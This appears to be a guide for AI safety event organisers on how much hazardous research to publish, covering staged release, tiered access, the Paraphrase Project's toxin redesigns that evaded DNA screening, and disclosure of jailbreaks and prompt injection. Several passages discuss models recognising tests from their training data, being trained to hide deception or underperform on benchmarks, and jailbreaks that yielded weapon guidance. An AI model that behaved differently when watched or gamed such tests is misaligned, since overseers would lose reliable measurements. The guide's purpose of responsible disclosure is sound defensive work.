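Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2023, when its ARC Evals team tested whether AI models could do dangerous things. That year he argued publicly for sharing more about the abilities and limits of existing models, especially agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks in several steps. He meant test tasks, results, accounts of strengths and weaknesses, and small design improvements that would be hard to leave out.

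His main reason was that people handle AI badly when they underestimate it. A developer that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on security, and may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments are more likely to act when they can see what models do. Companies already working on AI as fast as they can learn less from such reports than outsiders do, so publication should increase caution more than speed. He estimated that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress, but called this a wild guess.

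Christiano also doubted that faster progress on agents was harmful in itself. If companies neglect agents now, a small investment may later produce a sudden jump in ability. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back about half a day later, and that a day of safety research when AI is very powerful would be worth perhaps twice as much as a day now. On those figures, the loss and the gain cancel out. He thought anything from zero to nine-tenths of a day was plausible for the first guess, so the net effect could be a loss or a gain.

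He also argued that agents built from language models were unusually safe, because they divide work into steps that people can read. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that companies would soon train agents on whole tasks, and that their reasoning would become harder to follow. Both were partly right, since developers now train agents heavily on long tasks, but the agents still write out reasoning and use tools made for people. Another reader noted that publishing test results could be justified without this argument, and Christiano agreed that either reason was enough.

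Christiano's case depends on somebody acting on the test results. In a survey that year, Soares said he expected tests to give people a false sense of security, and that there was no workable plan for what to do once a dangerous ability appeared. Christiano can answer that a plan is even less likely if nobody knows what models can do. Even so, his estimate of the benefit depends heavily on how governments and companies respond, and test results alone don't make them respond well.

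Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, ran the survey because it wanted to fund better measurements of language models. To guard against the unilateralist's curse, it first asked 47 senior people in the field whether this would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea, although 11 had felt torn at first. The replies are better evidence than one funder's opinion, but the foundation's staff chose whom to ask and the replies weren't anonymous, so people who hoped for grants may have been reluctant to object.

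Evaluators can also reduce the harm through how they report results. One commenter worried that companies would compete for the highest score on tests of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best performance on each task, without naming the model. ARC Evals had done something similar by reporting how many of the agents it tested completed each task.

### What secrecy costs

When researchers keep their work private, the first thing they lose is criticism. Soares expected MIRI to get less useful feedback from visitors and from scientists elsewhere, and to bear the full loss. Confidential reviewers can replace some of this feedback, but they usually already share the author's assumptions.

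Other people may also discover a withheld idea on their own. Christiano gives an example from capabilities research, prompting a language model to reason step by step, which is now a standard technique. It appeared independently several times within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and people inside OpenAI had discussed it earlier. When an idea is that easy to find, keeping it quiet delays other developers very little, and safety researchers who haven't heard of it waste time finding it again.

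Secrecy hurts newcomers more than established researchers, because newcomers most need public work to their name and established researchers can send drafts to friends. It also gives the organisation fewer chances to work with outsiders and find out who is good. Soares listed this among the main drawbacks of MIRI's policy and was willing to work to offset it.

Finally, outsiders can't check claims about private work. MIRI had worked for years on how an AI system could trust a successor it designs. In 2018 Soares reported that he had solved the original version of this problem, and said a paper would come out soon, or at least eventually. In the meantime, readers had only his word. Publication doesn't guarantee a check either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot in which none of ten published alignment papers cited independent verification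 of its main claim.

Donors have the same problem as readers. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone asked for a list of MIRI's recent projects and their costs. For any project too dangerous to describe, the commenter wanted at least the hours and type of work. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that MIRI's reason for not publishing a complete list wasn't fear of speeding up AI. MIRI wanted freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, and preferred donors who accepted that. Speaking for himself, he said that a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". He may well be right about the bet, but a donor cannot tell a good bet that failed from a bad one. The commenter reasonably asked why anyone should choose MIRI over charities that answer such questions.

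Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Navaie proposes a four-level scale of disclosure, so that others can check a claim in some way even when its full details are not public. He also proposes a procedure for settling disputes about information hazards. A private project could also publish its negative results, its budget and the names of the outsiders who have read its work, none of which would help anyone train a model.

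### When companies hold research back

AI companies give similar reasons for publishing less. In 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end. Anthropic said the same year that it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. According to a statement quoted in the forum thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp public*, Anthropic treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and formally reviews difficult cases for information hazards.

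It is hard to tell how much of this restraint is commercial. A method that trains models more cheaply is a capability hazard if competitors learn of it, but it is also a valuable trade secret. A company would keep it private whether it cared only about profit or only about safety. Conjecture's rule against revealing interest in a known technique also serves both safety and commercial interests, though the company says the policy is not meant to protect its reputation.

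The motives lead to different decisions only in certain cases. A company concerned with safety should be willing to publish findings that embarrass it, such as a failure of its own safeguards that it has since repaired. It should share restricted safety results with researchers at rival companies who promise not to use them to improve products. It should also hold back a method that would speed up the whole industry, even when publishing would bring prestige and recruits. Evidence on these three points would be a better guide to a company's motives than the number of papers it publishes.

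Disclosures meant to help the public can also help competitors. Some people want companies to publish internal measurements of progress and let staff describe how they use unreleased models. A critic argues that such details would show rivals which research direction works and help them raise money. That would give companies little reason to disclose first. Requiring every company to disclose would remove some of the disadvantage, but rivals could still learn from one another.

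### Safety research as training data

Developers train language models on public text, which can include papers and forum posts about AI safety, so future models may learn how researchers measure their safety. Hobbhahn and Chan list this among the smaller reasons for caution. Developers can filter such text out of the training data, but no filter will catch everything, and copies, summaries and discussions of a paper may survive after the paper itself is removed.

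Alignment research could do harm in two ways if it ends up in a model's training data. A model that has read a description of a test may recognise the test and behave differently during it, which would spoil the measurement even without any intent to deceive. Also, because a language model learns by predicting text, training on many descriptions of AI systems that deceive their makers might make it more likely to act like one. Hobbhahn and Chan mention only the first danger, and only as a possibility.

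A related risk is that a company may train its model to pass a good test for deception once researchers publish it. The model could learn to avoid the kinds of deception in the test but keep kinds nobody had thought of. Hobbhahn and Chan compare this to leaking an exam and recommend keeping some safety tests in reserve.

Withholding everything would be a poor answer to any of these problems, because other researchers need to know how a test works before they can trust its results, and developers learn from accounts of how models fail. An author can usually meet both needs by publishing the method, the overall results and a few examples, and giving the full set of test questions only to people who ask. Some authors also put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find and exclude them from training data. This works only if developers look for the string and people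 who copy the file leave it in.

The argument about shaping behaviour is harder to apply to a single paper, because the internet already contains decades of fiction and commentary about rogue machines and one report adds very little. Developers can decide what to train on, so they are better placed to deal with this than thousands of authors who would each have to censor themselves.

### What this means for a weekend project

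Most hackathon projects will have no noticeable effect on capabilities, because the teams have little time or experience and far less computing power than the companies that build leading models. Hobbhahn and Chan tell people on an unmentored first project not to worry much about this. Nanda says such a project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a real advance. He often saw newcomers become very stressed about advancing capabilities and thought they should concentrate on learning.

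Organisers should therefore let teams publish alignment work by default, and not send every interpretability report to an expert just because of its subject. One extra question on the submission form would be enough: "Does your main result make a model cheaper to train, faster to run or better at general tasks?" A team that answers "no" needs no further check on this point. If the answer is "yes", a reviewer who knows the field can ask whether the improvement is new and whether it would still work on a much larger model. If either answer is no, as will usually be the case, the team can publish.

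In the rare remaining case, the organisers could ask the team to show the work, before posting it, to two or three experienced researchers who must reply by a set date. This is Hobbhahn and Chan's private circulation with a time limit, so that a newcomer doesn't lose credit for the work. Weeks of delay are hard to justify for a small improvement that a company could find in an afternoon's experiment.

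A team that tests models should publish how it built the test, how many questions it used and how each model did, the sort of information Christiano wanted people to share. If the test measures deception or another behaviour that developers might train a model to hide, the team should withhold most of the questions and explain how other researchers can request them.

Organisers also influence capabilities through the projects they reward. Nanda hoped for a field where people admire results for what they teach about models and attach no special prestige to raising a model's score. Since teams work towards the judging criteria, an alignment event should reward findings about why models behave as they do, not the biggest gain on a standard benchmark.

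## Choosing how much to release and to whom

When a reviewer decides against publishing a finding in full, the team can still leave out details, publish only a summary, delay publication, or give the sensitive parts to people who ask for them and pass a check. Most restricted projects combine several of these.

### Leaving out details

Redaction works best when the danger lies in a part that the team can remove, such as a list of prompts. Readers still learn the finding, and defenders still get a warning. "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022), for example, reported its finding but left out the operational detail. The main drawback is that other researchers can't repeat the work exactly, so a mistake in the withheld part may go unnoticed.

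A team can also design a dataset to leave out the most dangerous material. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), published in 2024, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions for measuring how much language models know that could help with biological, chemical or computer attacks. Questions about the most dangerous facts would have given those facts away, so the researchers asked about neighbouring knowledge, such as what someone would need to understand first, and had experts remove sensitive questions. They assumed that a model that does badly on the neighbouring questions probably doesn't know the dangerous facts either.

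That assumption is also the weak point, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the published questions while it still knew the dangerous facts. To discover this, an outsider would need the kind of questions that the researchers withheld.

Redaction fails when readers can work out the missing part from the rest of the report. Two redacted reports on the same subject may also fill each other's gaps. Withholding a short program protects less than it used to, because AI coding tools can often rebuild one from a clear description of the method. Before approving a redacted report, a reviewer could give it to a colleague who hasn't seen the original and ask how long they would need to work out what is missing.

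### Publishing only a summary

If the method itself is hazardous, the team may have to withhold it as well. A summary could say that the team tested four filters, that each failed more than a fifth of the time, and that their makers have the details. This gives customers enough to start asking questions and attackers little to work with.

When researchers publish only a summary, readers have to take the claim on trust and the authors get less credit. A summary also can't prevent an idea hazard, because it still reveals the idea. For a finding that consists mostly of one dangerous idea, the choice is between publishing it and telling only the people who can act on it.

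### Waiting

Delaying publication protects people if somebody uses the time to prepare. But during the delay, people who don't know about a weakness can't protect themselves, and the researchers may lose credit to someone who publishes first.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the best-known delayed release in AI. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model's text and how to detect it. By November, OpenAI had a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but it considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse.

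The delay therefore produced some useful research, but OpenAI didn't control how long it lasted. The two students who replicated the full model released their version in August, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the delay worked, that the danger was small or that nobody noticed the misuse. Each stage also gave direct evidence only about the versions already released, while the worry was about the larger ones.

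A team that delays publication should say what it is waiting for. "Until the maker has repaired the filter" is better than "for three months", since three months may pass without anyone doing anything. The team should also set a final date, or a slow maker could hold up the work indefinitely. People who report security flaws usually agree on or announce such a deadline.

### Giving access on request

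A team can publish its report and let people apply for access to the remaining material. Approved applicants can then check the work, and the team has a record of who holds the material.

Biohub, which offers biological AI models through an online platform, restricts certain keywords and sequences. Researchers can apply to use them through Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, but a review may take up to 30 days. Everyone else can use the platform without waiting, so the delay affects only the few whose work involves sensitive subjects, probably including people working on vaccines and treatments.

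Developers can also keep a model on their own computers and let people use it remotely. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, is available this way. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) classifies it as running on a secure server, free of charge, for users who log in. The repository covers between 10 and 20 examples of how developers of biological AI tools handle misuse. It records what the developers have stated, which doesn't establish how well the safeguards work.

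Under these arrangements, the owner of a server can refuse a request, notice suspicious use and close an account. Once an approved person has downloaded a dataset, the owner must rely on that person's promise. As in Conjecture's calculation, the chance of a leak grows with each person who has a copy. A team should therefore send only the part needed to answer the applicant's question.

An identity check shows who someone is and where they work, but not what they intend to do. It also favours people at well-known institutions. Many hackathon participants would fail an affiliation test, and a newcomer could be refused access to follow-up work on their own project.

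### The Paraphrase Project

Tiered access sorts material by hazard and gives the more hazardous tiers only to vetted people. Microsoft and its partners used it for the Paraphrase Project, which they published in *Science* in October 2025.

The project began in late 2023, when Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Microsoft scientist Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used openly available AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin thousands of times, changing the protein's sequence while trying to preserve its structure and active parts. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. Most DNA companies' screening software looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, helped test the designs,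 and existing screening systems did not detect them.

This was all done on computers, and nobody made the redesigned toxins to see whether they worked. But the weakness affected a defence that much of the industry relied on, so the researchers had to decide whom they could tell. Jake Beal, who works for a company that makes screening software, helped them settle on a rule that they could tell anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. This works in a small specialist field, where such people would learn little, but nearly everyone at a hackathon might qualify. The rule also doesn't account for capable people who may never have thought of the idea.

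The partners worked confidentially for ten months on ways to test and repair the software, using an approach borrowed from computer security. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they delayed public disclosure until companies had widely adopted the repairs. Microsoft Research's *Ideas* (2025), a podcast with four of the authors, lists a preprint from December 2024, so the work was public about ten months before the journal article.

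The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could repeat the work, while others wanted restraint. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience described the review of an early report on the project. He said the reviewers' opinions depended on their own tolerance for risk, and the most cautious tended to have the most influence because authors remove information until every reviewer is satisfied. As a result, authors can remove too much even though nobody decided that they should.

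Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops AI models of proteins, had a different experience. His company asked its reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they reached agreement fairly easily. They were judging a different product, so the instruction may not be why they agreed, but it is easy to copy.

The Paraphrase team gave its data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Researchers who want access state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and a trusted organisation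 will take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement permanently. Microsoft says that, to its knowledge, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

It is not known how many requests IBBIS has received or granted, so outsiders can't tell whether researchers use the system, whether the committee turns away people with good reasons for access, or whether it approves everyone. One of IBBIS's staff, Tessa Alexanian, is also an author of the study, so IBBIS isn't fully independent of it. There is no sign that this has affected any decision, but publishing yearly totals of requests and approvals would help show whether it has.

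Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested the repaired software again and reported the results in July 2026 in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They cut redesigned sequences into short fragments, as someone might do to order a dangerous gene in pieces and assemble it later. Without further changes, two of the four tools reliably recognised the redesigns from fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. The makers of the other two had to supply different versions, which did better. On fragments of that length, the tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

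So the repairs largely held, although some of the paper's authors came from the companies that make the screening tools, and an independent test would be more convincing. The paper also cites laboratory experiments with harmless proteins, which suggest that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the repaired software. Nobody had that reassurance in late 2023. Wittmann and colleagues expect similarity-based screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

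The July paper also shows a drawback of redaction. It identifies the tools only by number and leaves the supplementary data with IBBIS, which keeps a list of the weaker products from attackers. However, a DNA company choosing software learns that the tools differ a good deal, but not which one to buy.

### Restricting pathogen data

The Paraphrase team restricted its own results. A February 2026 paper in *Science* by Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposes that governments restrict some of the data that other people use to train AI models. Newsmax reported that more than 100 researchers endorsed the proposal.

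Some biological AI models learn from genetic sequences much as language models learn from text. EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for its model ESM-3. According to Sofroniew, this made the model worse at some tasks, such as predicting how well a virus will survive and spread, and so less useful to people who develop vaccines. If the data are public, others can also easily undo the precaution by training an open model further on the missing sequences. Restricting the data at the source would affect every developer.

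The proposal has five levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and would restrict only a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data. Its main precedent is medical privacy, where researchers apply to use sensitive records and governments check the applications. Jassi Pannu, one of the authors, said that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where no one can see who downloads it. The authors also want governments to reassess the restrictions regularly and make sure they don't shut out scientists from poorer institutions and countries.

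One objection is that much pathogen data is already public, so controls help only to the extent that a model could learn something from the new data that it couldn't learn from the old. Another is that the proposal depends on identifying which datasets pose a meaningful risk, and Pannu acknowledged that no framework with expert backing yet does this. Controls that covered too much data would slow the sharing of virus sequences during an outbreak, when days matter. The controls would also be only as strong as those of the most permissive country that holds the same data.

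The comparison with medical records is helpful but incomplete. A leaked record mainly harms the patient it describes, while a leaked pathogen dataset could contribute to harm anywhere, which is a reason to give fewer people access and check them more strictly. But the harm from a leaked medical record is familiar, whereas the danger from pathogen data depends on what future models will be able to do. Pannu said she wasn't claiming to know that the worst case would happen, only that it was worth trying to prevent. Her argument is a fair one for restricting a small amount of data, but it gets weaker as the amount grows.

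At a hackathon, such a dataset is most likely to come from people tidying up existing ones. If a team collects scattered measurements of how mutations change a virus, checks them and puts them in one file, that file is more useful for training a model than any of its sources. The reviewer should treat it as new data even though all the measurements were already public.

### Saying that something is missing

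A team that withholds anything can publish a note saying so. Readers then know that the report is incomplete, defenders can ask for more, and it is harder to use safety as an excuse for hiding poor results. In July 2026, Navaie proposed a scheme for documenting and checking alignment research that includes such notes. The scheme's "disclosure ladder" has four levels, which the last column of the table applies to an invented project that tests jailbreak prompts.

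| Level | What the authors release | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation method, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties | Everything, including the prompts |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without sensitive prompts, model weights or attack details, and with a logged reason | Success rates and the testing method |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who will repeat or attack the work | The full list of prompts, to two other laboratories |
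| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for withholding it now, and the material itself when the risk falls or a safeguard exists | A notice now, and the prompts after the developer has retrained the model |

The ladder is meant to separate the evidence for a claim from the ability to reproduce something dangerous. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish how they ran a trial and what side effects they found, but not how to make the drug. The separation is harder in research on attacks, where the most convincing evidence that an attack works is often the attack itself. The levels also overlap, since a team could show its prompts to two laboratories now and to everyone next year, and none of them covers material that should never be released.

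Navaie's procedure for deciding on a restriction starts with a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert on the subject. They sign a form that covers:

1. who could misuse the material, how and on what scale;
2. how plausible that is and how much harm it would do;
3. whether redaction, combining the data or controlled access would reduce the risk;
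4. which level of the ladder applies;
5. a date or condition for looking at the decision again.

The committee then records the level, the kind of material withheld, the review date and its members' names in a public log. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the choice of committee or a failure to review the decision on time. A new committee decides the challenge, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision. For claims that people use to justify deploying an AI system, Navaie wants a permanent body with recorded minutes.

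The procedure requires people who want secrecy to explain why, which is a good check on reviewers who remove material until everyone is comfortable. Navaie treats a missing part of the form as a reason to refuse the restriction. That is reasonable in a laboratory with time to finish the paperwork. But at an event, the team least able to describe a hazard in the time available may have found the worst one, so organisers should keep the material private for a fixed period while someone completes the form.

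The public log, like an event's internal record of decisions, should not describe the hazard in detail, so broad categories are safest. If an event restricts only one or two projects, even a broad category may identify them, so the organisers might do better to publish yearly totals.

Naming committee members makes them accountable, but volunteers may refuse to serve if they expect angry messages from a team whose work they held back. An event could give the team the members' names and publish only their roles.

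Navaie's empirical evidence concerns how alignment researchers check their work, and doesn't test the ladder. In a pilot, Navaie alone read and scored ten papers and found no independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break the main claim in any of them. Four papers were on training models from human feedback, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness, meaning how well models withstand unusual or hostile inputs. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of alignment papers with such checks runs from 0 to 27.8%. The method would also miss any check published after the paper. A study of at least 30 papers, with two people scoring each, is under way.

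Even so, the result is a reason for concern about controlled access, which preserves scientific checking only if some vetted researchers apply for the material and check the work. If researchers seldom check papers whose materials are freely available, they will probably check restricted ones even less often. A team that chooses L2 could therefore find one willing checker before publication and give that person the files, without waiting for requests that may never come.

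Navaie describes the scheme as a proposal, not a validated intervention. A trial with a real conference, funder or laboratory is the last of four planned stages of testing. Event organisers can borrow the form and the log, which take few resources to use, but they have no evidence yet that either leads to better decisions.

### Matching the release to the output

Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist who spoke at the National Academies workshop, thought researchers should share their work openly by default and control access only when there is a very specific need. The table starts from the same default. Its suggestions follow from the arguments and cases described so far, but nobody has tested them as a set. "Serious hazard" means an expert has judged that the output would make grave harm materially easier.

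| Output | No serious hazard | Serious hazard |
|---|---|---|
| General idea | Publish | Tell only those who can act on it, because redaction leaves nothing to publish |
| Overall results, such as failure rates | Publish | Publish, without naming products that are still exposed |
| Method | Publish | Publish a summary, and the rest after a repair if one is possible |
| Test inputs, such as prompts or sequences | Publish, or keep some back if developers might train on them | Give access on request, or to one chosen checker |
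| Dataset for training models | Publish | Remove the sensitive part and put it in a restricted tier |
| Code that carries out an attack | Publish with the report | Give it only to the people repairing the flaw |
| Code for a defence | Publish | Publish the program without its list of dangerous items |
| Model weights | Publish | Let people use the model on a server, or don't release it |

Several rows can apply to one project. For example, a team that finds a flaw in a DNA screening tool could publish its overall results, send its test sequences to the tool's maker and delay publishing the method.

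The measures in the right-hand column create work that continues after the event. If an event restricts five outputs, each output attracts four requests a year, and a careful check of each request takes two hours, the checks take 40 hours a year for as long as the material exists. Jaime Yassif of NTI told the same workshop that managed access will cost a lot of money, that independent academics and small start-ups can't afford it, and that government funders need to help pay for it. A volunteer committee that disbands after the prize-giving is even less able to sustain it.

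The team shouldn't do the checking itself, because a newcomer flattered by an email from a distant professor is badly placed to find out whether the professor sent it. If the organisers have no permanent staff, a company whose product has the flaw can hold the material while it fixes the flaw, though the company has an interest in keeping the material from other people. Alternatively, a university or established charity that helps run the event may already have staff who handle requests for confidential data. If so, the organisers should include its role in the terms that entrants accept.

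For biology, a specialist body would be better. IBBIS already has a committee and a procedure. Another possibility is the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, whose members maintain a shared definition of the DNA sequences that screening should catch. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi report in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that the consortium has agreements for sharing sensitive data and is setting up a permanent group to coordinate between people who find weaknesses in screening tools and those who maintain them. Neither body is known to accept files from hackathons, so organisers would have to ask before the event.

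More help may come from NTI. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends tiered access for biological AI models. Yassif wrote the following month that NTI would next define the risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate such access. A small organiser could use a ready-made platform far more easily than build one.

The person who checks requests should contact each applicant through an address found independently, such as the one on an institution's website, and ask what question they would use the material to answer. An applicant without an institution could name an established researcher who will vouch for them. The checker should record what they sent, to whom and on what terms, and the organisers should choose someone in advance to take over from them.

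If nobody suitable will take the job of granting access, the organisers shouldn't advertise that access is available. They can publish a summary, state that the rest is unavailable, and ask two named people to keep an encrypted copy until a review date. Deleting the material would be safer still, but then nobody could ever check the team's claim.

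## Reporting flaws and meeting the rules of publication venues

A team that finds a weakness in a system someone else runs has to decide whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. If the team later submits the work to a conference, the organisers may ask how it handled the weakness and what it did about possible misuse.

### Telling the people who can fix a flaw

*On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to disclose a flaw. Researchers can tell only the company responsible, which keeps the flaw from attackers but lets the company ignore it. They can publish everything at once, which puts pressure on the company but exposes its users until a fix is available. Or they can report the flaw privately and announce a date after which they will publish it. This third method, coordinated disclosure,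 is standard practice in security research and has five steps.

1. Confirm the flaw by reproducing it, and write down how.
2. Find out who can fix it and how they accept reports.
3. Report it to them privately, with its likely effects and the steps to reproduce it.
4. Set a date for publication.
5. Publish, normally once users have had time to install the repair.

The first step takes more care with a language model than with ordinary software, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A team should record the model's version, its settings, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. Somebody else should then try to repeat the result. OpenAI has a security engineer check every flaw it finds in other people's software before reporting it. If a security engineer found the flaw, a different one checks it. At an event, a mentor from outside the team could do the check.

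The second step can identify more than one contact. Koch and colleagues list the supplier of a faulty component, the developer who used it, the platform that distributes the product and the government agency responsible for the market. A team reporting a flaw in a chatbot that is built on another company's model and sold through an app store might reasonably write to all four.

Trail of Bits, a security research company, follows a "90+30" rule for disclosing flaws. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor 90 days from the private report to make a patch available. If the vendor does, the company waits another 30 days before publishing the details. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for up to 14 more days. The table applies the rule to four cases, counting from the day of the report.

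| What the vendor does | When Trail of Bits publishes |
|---|---|
| Releases a patch on day 40 | Day 70 |
| Releases a patch on day 90 | Day 120 |
| Gets extra time and releases a patch on day 100 | Day 104 |
| Releases no patch and proposes no other date | Day 90 |

Users get 30 days to install a patch in the first two cases but only four days in the third, presumably because the vendor has already used up the extra time. Trail of Bits can also publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the flaw is very severe or the fix is unusually complicated.

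OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. "We do not commit to strict publication timelines," the company writes. It usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but it may publish without consent in several circumstances, including when attackers are exploiting the flaw, the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't acted diligently, or publication is essential to protect people's safety.

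There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since OpenAI uses AI to search software for flaws and may find them faster than the volunteers who maintain open-source projects can repair them. But a vendor with no deadline has less reason to hurry, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is being patient or has let the matter drop. A team of newcomers lacks OpenAI's record-keeping staff and name recognition among vendors, so it is better off announcing a deadline and agreeing to extend it if the vendor shows progress.

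If an event's report has a 90-day deadline, somebody must follow it up three months after the participants have gone home, so the organisers should put that date in their own calendar. In the meantime, they could publish a short notice naming the team, so that the participants have something to show for their work.

### Where AI flaws fit badly

Of 264 AI companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI flaws, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The table shows how often the companies' policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws they named.

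| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a company's model | 9 | 1 |
| Planting instructions that a model then follows (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting a model past its safety training (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by a model | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems or threaten their own property. They are much less willing to accept reports of jailbreaks, which AI safety events are likely to produce. Google's reasons were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. The first reason is fair if the result is a rude chatbot, but not if the model explains how to make a weapon, since the people at risk are not its users.

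Piao and colleagues collected the policies up to August 2025, and some companies have since changed theirs. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Anthropic has opened a programme for jailbreaks that make its Claude Fable 5 model assist with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI also run bounty programmes for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but these accept only selected researchers and bind them to secrecy. Anthropic's terms require secrecy even about flaws it has already repaired, unless it consents to disclosure. A team that plans to publish should therefore read the terms before joining such a programme.

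A second difficulty is that the same attack often works on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, describes universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, as coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs. Companies don't normally pass on the reports they receive, so the person who found the flaw has to tell each affected company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

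Choosing a publication date is also harder when a flaw affects several vendors. If one company repairs the flaw in a week and another needs three months, publishing 30 days after the first patch exposes the second company's users for nearly two months. The team should give all the companies the same final date and publish nothing attackers could use before then. In these cases, Trail of Bits may ask for help from an outside coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has brokered software repairs since 1988.

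A third difficulty is that a developer who has published a model's weights can't recall the copies that people have downloaded or adapted, so a patch protects only those who switch to the new model. Delaying publication is still useful if it gives companies that rely on the model time to add a filter, but waiting longer than that protects few people. If the attack could contribute to grave harm, the team should withhold the working prompts indefinitely, because they won't become safe to publish later.

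Companies sometimes don't respond to reports of flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, at the address it gave for such reports, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, say they have had to approach people they know inside companies to get findings noticed. Newcomers seldom have such contacts, so organisers should send the report on the team's behalf and, if nobody replies, take it to CERT/CC or a government agency.

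Some weaknesses, such as people's trust in a familiar voice, have no vendor to fix them. The team can still warn the organisations most at risk, but a repair deadline makes no sense, so the decision about publication again depends on whether it would help defenders more than attackers.

### A shared system for reports

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues argued that AI needs the kind of reporting system that software security already has. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises their three proposals:

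- a standard report form, with rules for researchers that include doing no harm to users, protecting privacy and reporting responsibly;
- a promise from companies not to sue good-faith researchers or ban their accounts;
- a "Disclosure Coordination Center", which would pass reports to every affected company and keep a public record of flaws and what companies did about them.

Longpre says that people who find a flaw can currently either email the developer and never hear about it again, or shame the company on social media. Neither ensures that the flaw gets fixed.

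The first proposal has advanced furthest. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that one form had seven fields and another 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers complained that reports lacked details. Most forms ask only for the model's name, but the same model may behave differently on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. After consulting 49 experts, the team built a free tool, also called FLARE-AI, that asks six required questions and shows others only when they are relevant. Users can then choose who should receive the report, or download it and send it themselves.

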